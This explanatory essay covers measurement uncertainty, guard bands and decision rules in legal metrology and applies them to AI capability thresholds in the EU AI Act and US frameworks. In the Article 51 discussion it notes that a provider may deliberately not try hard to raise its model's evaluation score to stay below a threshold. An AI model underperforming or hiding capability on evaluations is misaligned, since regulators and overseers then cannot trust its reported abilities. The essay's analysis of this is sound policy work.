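# Measurement uncertainty in legal limits and in AI capability thresholds

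## Legal limits, noisy measurements and AI capability thresholds

Many laws attach consequences to a measured quantity. A driver pays a fine for exceeding a certain speed. A manufacturer may not sell a new diesel car in the European Union if it emits more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the official test. Since August 2025, companies that develop AI models have had extra duties under EU law once the computation used for training passes a fixed figure. The law states each limit exactly, but no measurement is exact, so officials and courts have had to decide how to treat results close to the limit. This problem is recent in AI regulation but has long been familiar in legal metrology, the part of law and public administration that regulates measurements and measuring instruments.

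Suppose a speed camera on a road with a 100 km/h limit shows 101, and its readings are normally distributed around the true speed with a standard deviation of 1.5 km/h. A car travelling at a lawful 99.5 km/h will produce a reading of 101 or more about one time in six. If 1,000 drivers pass at exactly 99 km/h, roughly 250 of them will get readings above 100. An authority that fines everyone with a reading above 100 will fine those 250, and it will miss about a quarter of the drivers who were doing 101. A more precise camera would make both errors less common but would not eliminate them.

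Metrologists call the two mistakes false rejection (failing something that respects the limit) and false acceptance (passing something that breaks it). OIML's *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal metrology* (2017), a guide from the intergovernmental body that writes model regulations for measuring instruments, describes the risk of such mistakes as unavoidable. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which of them to tolerate, because without a rule two courts could treat the same reading of 101 km/h differently. The authority can take the reading at face value, which metrologists call shared risk, or it can fine only from, say, 104 km/h, leaving a guard band between the limit and the point where the decision changes. A rule that spares nearly every innocent driver also spares more of the guilty ones, so the choice requires a judgement about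 how bad a wrongful fine is compared with an unpunished offence.

### Error, uncertainty and the checking of instruments

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to find, and it needs a precise definition. A driver who brakes on seeing a camera is going slower at the camera than their average over the last kilometre, so two accurate instruments can report different speeds. Exhaust emissions are harder to define, because the milligrams per kilometre depend on how hard the driver accelerates and how cold the engine is. Regulators have to specify a pattern of driving before "80 mg/km" means anything.

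Measurement error is the measured value minus a reference value. If a shopkeeper puts a one-kilogram reference weight on a scale and the display shows 1.003 kg, the error is +3 grams. OIML writes this as E = Y(I) − Y(S), where Y(I) is the value the instrument indicates and Y(S) is the value a measurement standard gives for the same quantity. Calculating the error requires a standard to stand in for the true value, which nobody can know perfectly.

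Measurement uncertainty is different from error, although everyday speech often confuses the two. It quantifies the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, and the usual symbol u stands for one standard deviation of that spread. Unlike the scale's error, which is a single signed figure, uncertainty has no sign. The +3 grams has its own uncertainty, since the reference weight is not perfectly known and the display may flicker.

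Part of the uncertainty is random. Weigh the same bag of flour five times and the last digit will wander, sometimes up and sometimes down, so that an average of the five is better than any one of them. The other part is systematic. A scale that nobody has zeroed may add the same two grams to every bag, and the average of a thousand weighings will still be two grams too high. A technician who tests the scale against a standard can estimate that offset and subtract it, but the estimate is imperfect and some doubt stays behind. If r is the random part for one weighing, s is the systematic doubt that remains and n is the number of independent weighings, the uncertainty of the average is

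u = √(r²/n + s²).

If r = 2 grams and s = 1 gram, a single weighing has an uncertainty of 2.2 grams. Four weighings reduce it to 1.4 grams and a hundred to 1.02 grams, but no number of weighings can reduce it below 1 gram.

A shopkeeper at the counter or a police officer at the roadside cannot work through this, so legal metrology handles most of it at an earlier stage. The rules set a maximum permissible error, the largest error that an instrument may have when someone checks it against a reference. If the rules allow 5 grams either way at one kilogram, the scale with an error of +3 grams passes. OIML notes that regulators have usually chosen these figures with the likely uncertainty in mind, and that a common practice limits the uncertainty of the reference to a fraction of the permissible error, such as a third or a fifth. For the shop scale, a fifth would mean a reference weight known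 to within one gram. However, a very small permissible error forces manufacturers to build more expensive instruments, and customers end up paying for them.

Checks cover both the design and the individual instrument. In type approval, a laboratory examines one or more specimens of a design, such as a new model of radar gun, and an authority approves the design before anyone sells or uses it. In verification, an inspector tests each radar gun and marks it if it passes. Many legal systems require repeat tests at fixed intervals, because a unit with a sound design can still drift or break. Both checks depend on traceability, a documented chain of calibrations that links the inspector's reference to a shared standard. Much of the argument about the camera has therefore taken place before a court sees the 101 km/h reading.

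### What an AI evaluation measures

An AI capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades its answers and combines the grades into a score, usually the share of tasks solved. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, distinguishes capability from loss, the amount of error in a model's predictions, which developers track during training. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computation, while ability at real tasks rises with occasional leaps. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at around 2×10^22 training operations.

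Some evaluations resemble school examinations. The benchmark MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers have also given their models the SAT, the American university entrance test. Evaluations of dangerous abilities more often give the model a long task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. For such tasks the model needs a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the wider work of prompting, tooling and tuning that an evaluator does to make the model show what it can do. The same model can score very differently if one evaluator asks for an answer in a single reply and another supplies a code editor, a notebook and fifty tries.

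The terms used for shop scales apply only partly to such a score. Like a scale reading, the score has a random component, because models usually generate text partly by chance. Repeating a test gives somewhat different answers, and averaging over runs helps. But there is no reference model with a known ability at cyberattack, as there are reference weights with a known mass. Without that reference value, Y(S), nobody can calculate an evaluation's error in the metrologist's sense or set a maximum permissible error. The measurand is also unsettled. It might be what the model does with this scaffold and this budget, or the most that anyone could get out of the model. An evaluator can measure the first directly, but legislators who worry about misuse presumably care about something closer to the second.

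### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a duty begins. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains one, though a much simpler numerical test comes first. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and singles out a class "with systemic risk". Providers of models in this class, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft and attack.

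According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The Commission, the Union's executive, can also add a model to the class by decision if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the legal test concerns a model's ability relative to other models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but form the basis of its enforcement, the Commission states that it does not read the phrase as a fixed level. The threshold will move as competitors improve, whereas the 80 mg/km limit for a car does not depend on what other cars emit.

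Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. It does not name a benchmark or a passing score. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability and calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

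*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives good reasons to start from compute: developers can estimate it before training, others can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. But the paper recommends compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. It cites research that found better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match an older model trained with 10^25 operations using about a sixteenth as many, or about 6×10^23, and stay far below the threshold.

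The measurand is also unsettled for training compute. The same article found no agreed standard for measuring it, and noted that most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Under the AI Act, the count also includes synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning. A model that used 9×10^24 operations in its final run and 2×10^24 in those other activities would therefore be under the threshold by the usual method but over it by the Act's. A definition removes most of the doubt here, leaving ordinary estimation error, for which the Commission's guidelines allow a margin of 30 percent.

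Once a model crosses the threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and to report it to two significant figures, for example 2.3×10^25. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider may submit with the notice "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite the total.

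The guidelines make the provider responsible for producing evidence, which should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and expected tool use. Officials will then consider whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question and how far the compute exceeds 10^25. Promising safeguards does not help, because a model with good safeguards still belongs to the class. Filing an objection does not suspend any duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the legal condition, and if the objection succeeds, they end only when the provider learns of the decision.

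Noisy scores already enter European law through this procedure. Suppose a provider whose model took 1.2×10^25 operations to train reports results two points below those of the leading models. The European Commission then has to judge whether the gap is real or due to chance variation in a single run. It also has to judge whether the provider tried as hard to raise its model's score as its rivals did with theirs, since a provider that wants to stay out of the class has a reason not to.

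In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, with the threshold still at 10^25. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, had already reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve local firms, and that the Commission could raise it alone through a delegated act, a measure by which it fills in or updates details of a law. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, and tens of models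 looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

Enforcement did change on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover and to have a model withdrawn from the market, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed arrangements for official evaluations. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the test. With that access, the Commission can do its own elicitation instead of relying on the provider's, though it may not have the staff to do so. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November in which campaigners,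 researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the Union to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

A benchmark-based rule may come later. Article 51 provides for delegated acts that add benchmarks and indicators. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, released six outside studies on classifying models, one of which proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities.

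### Thresholds in American law and company policy

American legislators have also started from compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the idea to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which President Trump revoked after returning to office, and to a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. California's later law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the 10^26 threshold.

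California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company sets its own thresholds. Several companies had written such documents before any law required them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set stricter security and deployment rules for higher capability levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels named "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels".

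Most of these levels are described in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, covers models that could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. No test measures this directly, so the company has to choose tasks, decide what score on them counts as meaningful help, and decide what to do when a model falls slightly short. The last decision is like the one about the driver at 101 km/h, except that the company running the test may also have written the limit and may have a product waiting for release.

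Legal systems handle uncertain measurements in several ways. Police forces subtract a fixed amount from every speed measurement, and some breath-alcohol laws require a second sample or define the offence by the reading itself. European regulators have multiplied an emission limit to allow for the imprecision of road tests. These methods were developed for instruments that an inspector could check against a standard, and for quantities that did not depend on how hard the tester tried. They may not all work when the reading is an AI model's score.

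## Rules for deciding when a result lies near the limit

A factory's permit allows at most 100 micrograms of zinc per litre of waste water. An inspector takes a sample, and the laboratory reports 97 micrograms per litre with a standard uncertainty of 4. The factory has probably kept to its permit, and OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) gives the usual method for calculating the probability that it has. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a body of eight international organisations, wrote the document, which metrologists mostly cite as JCGM 106.

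### The probability that an item conforms

Let T be the limit, y the result and u its standard uncertainty. Let Y be the true concentration in the sample, which nobody knows. Suppose the laboratory knew very little about Y beforehand and its errors follow a normal distribution. After the measurement, its knowledge of Y is then a normal distribution with centre y and standard deviation u. Subtracting y and dividing by u gives the standard normal distribution, which has centre 0 and standard deviation 1, so

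P(Y ≤ T) = P((Y − y)/u ≤ (T − y)/u) = Φ((T − y)/u),

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below z.

For the zinc sample, (100 − 97)/4 is 0.75 and Φ(0.75) is 0.77, so there is a 77 percent probability that the water was within the limit. A result of 92 would give 98 percent, and a result of 103 would give 23 percent. A result of exactly 100 gives 50 percent whatever the measurement uncertainty. Where the law sets a minimum instead of a maximum, the formula becomes Φ((y − T)/u). OIML's 2012 guide gives the example of a drinks can that must withstand 490 kilopascals. A can bursts at a measured 509.7, with an uncertainty of 8.6, so the probability that it met the requirement before the test is 99 percent.

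This formula applies only if the item has one measurable property, expressed as a single number, and the property's definition is precise enough to give it an essentially unique true value. Otherwise, neither Y nor a probability about Y has a definite meaning.

The laboratory must also know how its errors are distributed and have corrected for every significant systematic effect it recognises. The formula does not account for unrecognised effects. If the instrument reads 5 micrograms too low and nobody has noticed, the best estimate for the sample is 102 and the probability of conformity is 31 percent, but the laboratory will report 77 percent. OIML's 2017 guide on legal metrology adds that the calculated probability is a degree of belief and assumes a measurement without mistakes. If a technician has swapped two bottles, the true value may be far from the reported one, whatever the size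 of u.

### Three decision rules

Given a probability of 77 percent, the inspector still needs a decision rule to pass or fail the sample. The simplest rule is to pass every sample with a result of 100 or less and fail the rest. This rule is called shared risk because the two parties agree that neither will benefit from the uncertainty. The 2012 guide also calls it simple acceptance.

Under guarded acceptance, a sample passes only if the result is at or below T − w, where w is the width of the guard band. To find w, decide how large a risk of passing a bad sample is tolerable, say 5 percent. Every sample that passes must then have at least a 95 percent probability of conforming:

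Φ((T − y)/u) ≥ 0.95, so (T − y)/u ≥ 1.645, so y ≤ T − 1.645u.

With u = 4, w is 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6, and the acceptance limit is 93.4.

Guarded rejection puts the band above the limit, so a sample fails only if the result is above T + w. The same algebra with the signs reversed gives T + w = 106.6. If a factory fails, the probability that it has broken the limit is at least 95 percent.

So the acceptance limit is 93.4, 100 or 106.6 depending on the rule, although the permit limit and the laboratory's work are the same in each case. The reported 97 fails under guarded acceptance, even though the water is three times as likely to be within the permit limit of 100 as over it. A result of 103 passes under guarded rejection, even though the water is three times as likely to be over the limit as within it. The meaning of "fail" therefore depends on the rule. Under guarded acceptance, it means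 that the factory has not shown that it conforms, which is a weaker statement than that it has broken its permit.

The 5 percent risk is a choice, and the guard band widens quickly as the tolerated risk shrinks. The guard band is 1.28u (5.1 micrograms here) for a 10 percent risk, 2.33u (9.3 micrograms) for 1 percent, and 3.09u (12.4 micrograms) for 0.1 percent. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking machined parts, uses a default of 2u, which gives a risk of at most 2.3 percent.

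These multipliers apply only if the laboratory knows u well. If it has estimated u from a few repeated measurements, it needs a wider band. The 2012 guide gives the example of nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to fatten animals. Some animals produce it naturally, so a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre applies. A laboratory measures ten prepared samples near the threshold and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. With only ten measurements, the multiplier for a 5 percent risk is 1.83 instead of 1.645, so a sample becomes suspect at 2.37 and goes on to a confirmation test. The same correction would widen the zinc guard band from 6.6 to 7.3.

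Nandrolone screening is an example of guarded rejection, which OIML associates with situations, such as speeding fines, where an authority wants clear evidence before it acts against someone. By contrast, according to OIML's 2017 guide, legal metrology uses only guard bands that make the test harder to pass when it approves new designs of measuring instrument.

### How one mistake trades against the other

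A factory owner is more likely to ask how often the factory's discharge will pass than what a given result implies about the water. If the true concentration is η, the results scatter around η with standard deviation u, and the probability of a pass is Φ((A − η)/u), where A is the acceptance limit. The table gives this probability under each of the three rules.

| True concentration | Guarded acceptance (93.4) | Shared risk (100) | Guarded rejection (106.6) |
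|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95 | 35% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 99 | 8% | 60% | 97% |
| 101 | 3% | 40% | 92% |
| 105 | 0.2% | 11% | 65% |
| 110 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 20% |

Every failure in the rows up to 99 is a false rejection, and every pass in the rows from 101 up is a false acceptance. Moving from the middle column to the left one cuts the chance of passing water at 105 from 11 percent to 0.2 percent, but lawful water at 95 then fails about two times in three. A factory under guarded acceptance has to keep its water well below 90 to be reasonably sure of passing, so the guard band works much like a stricter limit. Under guarded rejection, a factory can discharge water at 105 and expect to pass most inspections.

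When the only outcomes are pass and fail, a guard band can favour the person who relies on the test or the person who has to pass it, but OIML stresses that it cannot favour both. Quality engineers call the risk of a wrong pass consumer's risk and the risk of a wrong fail producer's risk, after the people each error usually harms.

Allowing a third outcome besides pass and fail helps somewhat. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), written by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) for the laboratories it accredits, includes rules with a "retest" zone. The zinc inspector could pass results up to 93.4, fail results above 106.6 and take another sample in between. If the scatter is purely random, the average of two results has an uncertainty of 2.8, and the retest zone shrinks to between 95.3 and 104.7. If the water's true zinc level is exactly 100, the average will still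 fall in the zone nine times out of ten, however many samples the inspector takes, because the zone shrinks at the same rate as the scatter.

Any rule that permits repeat tests must also specify how to combine the results. Under shared risk, water at 101, slightly over the limit, passes a single test 40 percent of the time. It passes 79 percent of the time if the factory may test three times and keep its best result, 35 percent if at least two of the three results must pass, and 33 percent if the inspector averages them. OIML's model regulations for instruments use both averages and minimum shares of passing results, such as two out of three.

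Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake. OIML's 2012 guide compares two measuring systems under shared risk for a product that has to fall within a range. When u is an eighth of the range, about 1.5 percent of all items are good but fail and 0.1 percent are bad but pass. When u is a fortieth of the range, the figures fall to 0.07 and 0.04 percent. The guide leaves it to the people concerned to decide whether the better system is worth the money.

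It also leaves them to set the acceptance limit, which it describes as a business or policy decision. UKAS gives the example of a gold miner who sorts ore by density and can reasonably keep a sample even when there is a 99 percent chance that it falls short, because checking it again costs less than throwing away gold. For a regulator worried about a poison in drinking water, wrongly accepting a sample is worse than wrongly rejecting one, so the regulator would want the guard band on the opposite side of the limit.

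### What the inspector knows about the population

The formula Φ((T − y)/u) assumes that the laboratory knew next to nothing before it measured. Often it knows a good deal, for instance from years of samples along the same river. Suppose that true concentrations in a district follow a normal distribution with mean y₀ and standard deviation u₀. The 2012 guide combines this with the new result by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The best estimate becomes a weighted average,

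y′ = (y₀/u₀² + y/u²) / (1/u₀² + 1/u²), with uncertainty u′ = u₀u / √(u₀² + u²).

If y₀ is 90, u₀ is 6 and the laboratory reports exactly 100, the best estimate is 96.9 with an uncertainty of 3.3. The probability of conformity is 82 percent, compared with 50 percent from the report alone. In a dirtier district with a mean of 110, the same report gives a probability of 18 percent. A surprising result is more likely to be partly due to measurement error, so the estimate moves back towards the district's mean.

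The population also determines how many mistakes of each kind an inspector will make over a year. OIML distinguishes the specific risk, which concerns one item with a known result, from the global risk, which concerns an item drawn at random before anyone has measured it. The next table shows the global risk for 1,000 samples from each district, with u = 4 as before. Of these samples, 48 break the limit in the cleaner district and 952 in the dirtier one.

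| Rule | Cleaner district: false acceptances | Cleaner district: false rejections | Dirtier district: false acceptances | Dirtier district: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance (93.4) | 1 | 271 | 2 | 39 |
| Shared risk (100) | 14 | 49 | 49 | 14 |
| Guarded rejection (106.6) | 39 | 2 | 271 | 1 |

In the cleaner district, guarded acceptance prevents 13 false acceptances but adds 222 false rejections. Even under shared risk, 49 of the 83 samples that fail there are lawful, so an inspector who concludes from a failed sample that the factory probably broke its permit will be wrong more often than right. This happens because many more factories are slightly under the limit than over it. In the dirtier district, guarded rejection lets through 271 unlawful samples to avoid failing 13 lawful ones.

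Both guard bands are based on a 5 percent risk, but none of these figures is 5 percent. That risk applies to a single sample whose result falls exactly on the acceptance limit, when the laboratory knows nothing else about the sample, and most results fall further from the limit.

A manufacturer with good records can work backwards from the global risk it wants. In one of OIML's examples, a maker of ball bearings knows that 4.2 percent of its output wobbles by more than the permitted 2 micrometres. It wants at most one bearing in 1,000 to be both defective and passed, and its test has an uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres. A limit of about 1.7 micrometres achieves this, with a guard band of only 1.3u, and the price is that 7.5 percent of the bearings it inspects are good ones that it rejects. (OIML's text describes these as a share of the bearings that fail, but the formula counts all bearings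 inspected.)

Using records of other items to help judge one item raises no question of fairness for bearings, but a factory owner might well object to failing an inspection because of what the neighbours discharge. The records are also useful only while the population stays the same. The 2012 guide assumes a stable production process, but people who know where the acceptance limit lies can change what they do, and the old distribution then no longer describes them.

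### The condition on shared risk

Shared risk is the easiest of the three rules to apply because nobody has to calculate a probability. OIML's 2017 guide recommends it for most work in legal metrology, provided the uncertainty is small compared with the permissible error. Many of OIML's model regulations already use it implicitly.

The condition uses expanded uncertainty, U = 2u, which for a normal distribution gives a range of y ± U that contains the true value with about 95 percent probability. For an instrument with a maximum permissible error MPE, the largest uncertainty that still allows shared risk is

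U ≤ f × MPE, where f is usually 1/3 or 1/5.

If a shop scale has a permissible error of 5 grams at one kilogram and f = 1/3, the inspector's test must have an expanded uncertainty of no more than 1.67 grams, so u can be at most 0.83 grams. At that maximum, a scale with a measured error of 3 grams has a 99 percent probability of conforming. The probability falls to 73 percent at 4.5 grams. At exactly 5 grams it is 50 percent, whatever the uncertainty. The cap on uncertainty narrows the range of results in which the doubt is serious. The risk of false acceptance exceeds 5 percent only above 3.6 grams, or above 4.2 grams if f is 1/5.

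If the uncertainty is too large, the test counts as failed, and someone has to find a better method or justify a larger permissible error. OIML concedes that some of its model regulations, including the one for ordinary weighing instruments, do not always meet this limit on uncertainty.

The factor of two between u and U is easy to overlook, and OIML overlooks it in its guide's main worked example. A laboratory tests a pressure gauge whose permissible error is 600 pascals, and the standard uncertainty u is about 105 pascals. OIML divides 105 by 600, gets roughly a sixth, and treats the condition of one third as comfortably met. But the guide defines that condition using U, which is about 210 pascals, or 35 percent of 600, and so slightly too large. In the same example, the acceptance limit for a guarded test with a 5 percent risk is about 425 pascals.

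Nearly all of the uncertainty in the gauge example comes from the laboratory's reference pressure. It contributes 102 pascals, and the combined uncertainty is only 106 because independent components add as squares. This is why the uncertainty of the reference has a separate cap. A manufacturer could fairly complain if a sound gauge failed because the laboratory had a poor reference standard, or if a different laboratory would have passed it.

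A limit on zinc has no permissible error to compare the uncertainty with, so the parties have to agree on a maximum uncertainty directly. Under a rule of this kind given by UKAS, a vehicle with a maximum weight of 2,200 kilograms passes if the measured value is below 2,200 kilograms and the expanded uncertainty is at most 100 kilograms. A permit could similarly accept results up to 100 micrograms from any laboratory with U of 10 or less. The laboratory in the example, with U = 8, would qualify.

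UKAS also compares a cap on u with a guard band for the same material, whose surface roughness has to lie between 1.5 and 1.9. With u = 0.05, a guard band of 2u rejects any sample measured above 1.8, and no accepted sample has more than a 2.3 percent chance of being outside the limits. Under shared risk with u capped at 0.05, fewer good samples fail, but a sample measured at 1.85 passes with a 16 percent chance of being outside the limits, and one measured at 1.9 passes with a 50 percent chance.

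Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. WELMEC's *Elements for deciding the appropriate level of confidence in regulated measurements* (2006), from the association of European legal metrology services, recommends shared risk with a cap of one third for measurements in trade. It warns that the same approach may not suit health care or court evidence, where a wrong result could lead to unsuitable treatment or a prison sentence.

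### Allowances that the limit already contains

Regulators usually allow for the uncertainty of the tests when they set a permissible error, but they do not always state this in writing. They also allow a larger error once an instrument is in use. WELMEC reports that this error has traditionally been twice the permissible error for new instruments, and the European directive on non-automatic weighing instruments (scales on which an operator places the load) prescribes the factor of two.

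This can lead to the same uncertainty being counted twice. Suppose the regulator wanted to be confident that true zinc concentrations stayed below 100, and so set the permit limit at 93.4. A laboratory that does not know this applies guarded acceptance and subtracts another 6.6, lowering the acceptance limit to 86.8. Water with a true concentration of 90, well within what the regulator considered safe, would pass 80 percent of the time with one allowance but 21 percent of the time with two.

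Allowing for uncertainty twice can also favour the polluter. Suppose the drafters of a regulation raised the limit to 106.6 so that nobody would be penalised for a laboratory's imprecision, and the inspector then fails only results above 113.2. Water at 110 would pass 79 percent of the time instead of 20. In both cases each official acts sensibly, and the fault is that nobody recorded the first allowance. OIML therefore asks drafters to state when a permissible error already allows for uncertainty.

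Double counting can also occur when calculating u. In OIML's example, a pressure gauge's reading drifts with temperature and humidity by up to 30 pascals either way. Some regulators count this drift as part of the test's uncertainty, and others regard it as already covered by the permissible error, so a laboratory has to know which convention applies. Similarly, WELMEC says that when a test is meant to measure how much an instrument's readings scatter, the laboratory should not also count that scatter as uncertainty about the result.

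People can also exploit an allowance. The owner of a petrol station can ask a repair company to set the pumps to deliver slightly too little fuel while staying within the permissible error of 0.5 percent. The pumps will all pass, although customers get slightly less fuel than they pay for. Some countries treat this as an offence, while others take no action. Where the law obliges repair companies to adjust pumps symmetrically around zero error, WELMEC expects them to comply because they could otherwise lose their licences. In the data WELMEC used as an illustration, the errors of different companies' pumps were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that few owners were doing this systematically.

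### Ignoring uncertainty, and keeping it out of sight

Customers sometimes ask a laboratory to decide pass or fail by comparing the result with the limit, without accounting for uncertainty. They may add that they accept the risk. UKAS does not allow accredited laboratories to agree to this, and its reasoning is persuasive.

If a specification is plus or minus 1 and the measured value is 0.5, the item almost certainly conforms when u is 0.1. The probability that it conforms falls to 37 percent when u is 2 and to 8 percent when u is 10. A laboratory that ignores uncertainty reports "pass" in all three cases, so a customer who accepts the risk without knowing u cannot know how large it is. Printing the uncertainty next to the verdict does not help, because the laboratory would have reached the same verdict with any other uncertainty. Such a pass also cannot be used as a link in a chain of calibrations,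 because each link must have its own uncertainty.

UKAS suspects that most of these customers have an unstated limit on uncertainty in mind, since few would accept an uncertainty a hundred times the size of the specification. The laboratory has to get the customer to state a figure, which then serves as the cap that makes shared risk legitimate. In one of UKAS's examples, a customer wants to know whether a thread can bear 10 newtons and asks the laboratory to ignore uncertainty. The laboratory explains that it can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons and offers to pull with 10.1 newtons instead. The customer agrees. If the thread survives, there is only a 2.3 percent chance that it bore less than the required load.

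In UKAS's view, a written standard must also specify how it has taken uncertainty into account, not just state that it has. For example, it could give the largest uncertainty it allows.

An inspector who visits thirty shops in a day cannot work through the measurement uncertainty at every counter, so field checks use simple rules. The inspector puts the reference weight on the scale, reads the display, and compares the error with the permissible error. Other people dealt with the uncertainty beforehand, when they chose the reference weight and set the test procedure. The check therefore differs from the practice that UKAS condemns, although it looks similar.

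Testing laboratories for electrical equipment use a formal version of this approach, which the International Electrotechnical Commission calls the accuracy method. The laboratory uses instruments whose permissible errors are below a stated size, keeps temperature and humidity within stated bounds, follows a written procedure and employs competent staff. It then treats the remaining uncertainty as negligible and does not calculate it for each test.

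OIML's 2017 guide accepts such shortcuts if someone has demonstrated and documented that the uncertainty is small. Someone more senior in the inspection authority than the inspector doing the test will normally do this, and the authority must be able to produce a credible figure for the uncertainty if a shopkeeper challenges the result. The guide also suggests that laboratories might use guard bands when they approve a new design, where an error affects every instrument built to it, and that inspectors might use shared risk in later periodic checks, where permissible errors are often larger.

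Once a scale has passed inspection, its permissible error gives a rough uncertainty for everything it weighs. If the permissible error is 5 grams and the true weight is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 grams of the displayed weight, the standard deviation is 5/√3, or about 2.9 grams. An official who later relies on one of the shop's weighings can calculate this number from the mark on the scale, though the shopkeeper never needs it.

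## What an AI capability score measures and how much it varies

To apply these decision rules to an AI model, a regulator needs a value for u, which it cannot work out without deciding what the score should measure. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real software projects. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4 percent of the problems per attempt. Its score is 52.9 percent if at least one of five attempts at a problem must succeed, and 15.5 percent if all five must.

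All three figures are correct and come from the same runs. The agent would exceed a threshold of 40 percent under one definition but not under the other two. Someone using an agent to break into computers would care most about the highest figure, because one success may be enough, while a company that leaves an agent unsupervised would care about the lowest.

### Choosing the measurand

The narrowest quantity to measure is the model's expected share of right answers on the exact questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the United States' standards agency, calls this "benchmark accuracy". Because the questions are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the model answering differently on different runs, so an evaluator can make u as small as they like by running the benchmark enough times.

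A broader measure, which NIST calls "generalized accuracy", is the expected success rate across the larger population of questions similar to those in the benchmark. It adds a second source of uncertainty, because the benchmark could have contained a different set of equally good questions. Repeating the same questions does not reduce this uncertainty. NIST analysed results from 22 models, and its intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, are wider than those for benchmark accuracy.

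Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. The second model is certainly better on these questions. But another hundred questions of the same kind would typically shift either count by about five, so the result is very weak evidence that the second model is better in general. Sometimes only the listed questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published question bank. Article 51 of the AI Act is about capabilities, though, and a model's success on 198 particular science questions presumably matters to legislators only as evidence about other questions.

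The measurand could also be the most that the model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, distinguishes this aim from comparing models under standard conditions. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's low score is then weak evidence of what it could have done. The uncertainty is lopsided because a properly graded success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may only show that the evaluator used the wrong prompt. Repeating the test with the same prompt will not show how much higher the score could go with a better one.

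NAAIMES asks evaluators to write a precise definition of what they are measuring before they start. The definition includes the rule for combining repeated attempts, such as taking the mean or the best of several.

### Where the variation comes from

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. If a company reports a two-point improvement from a single run, the difference may be due to chance.

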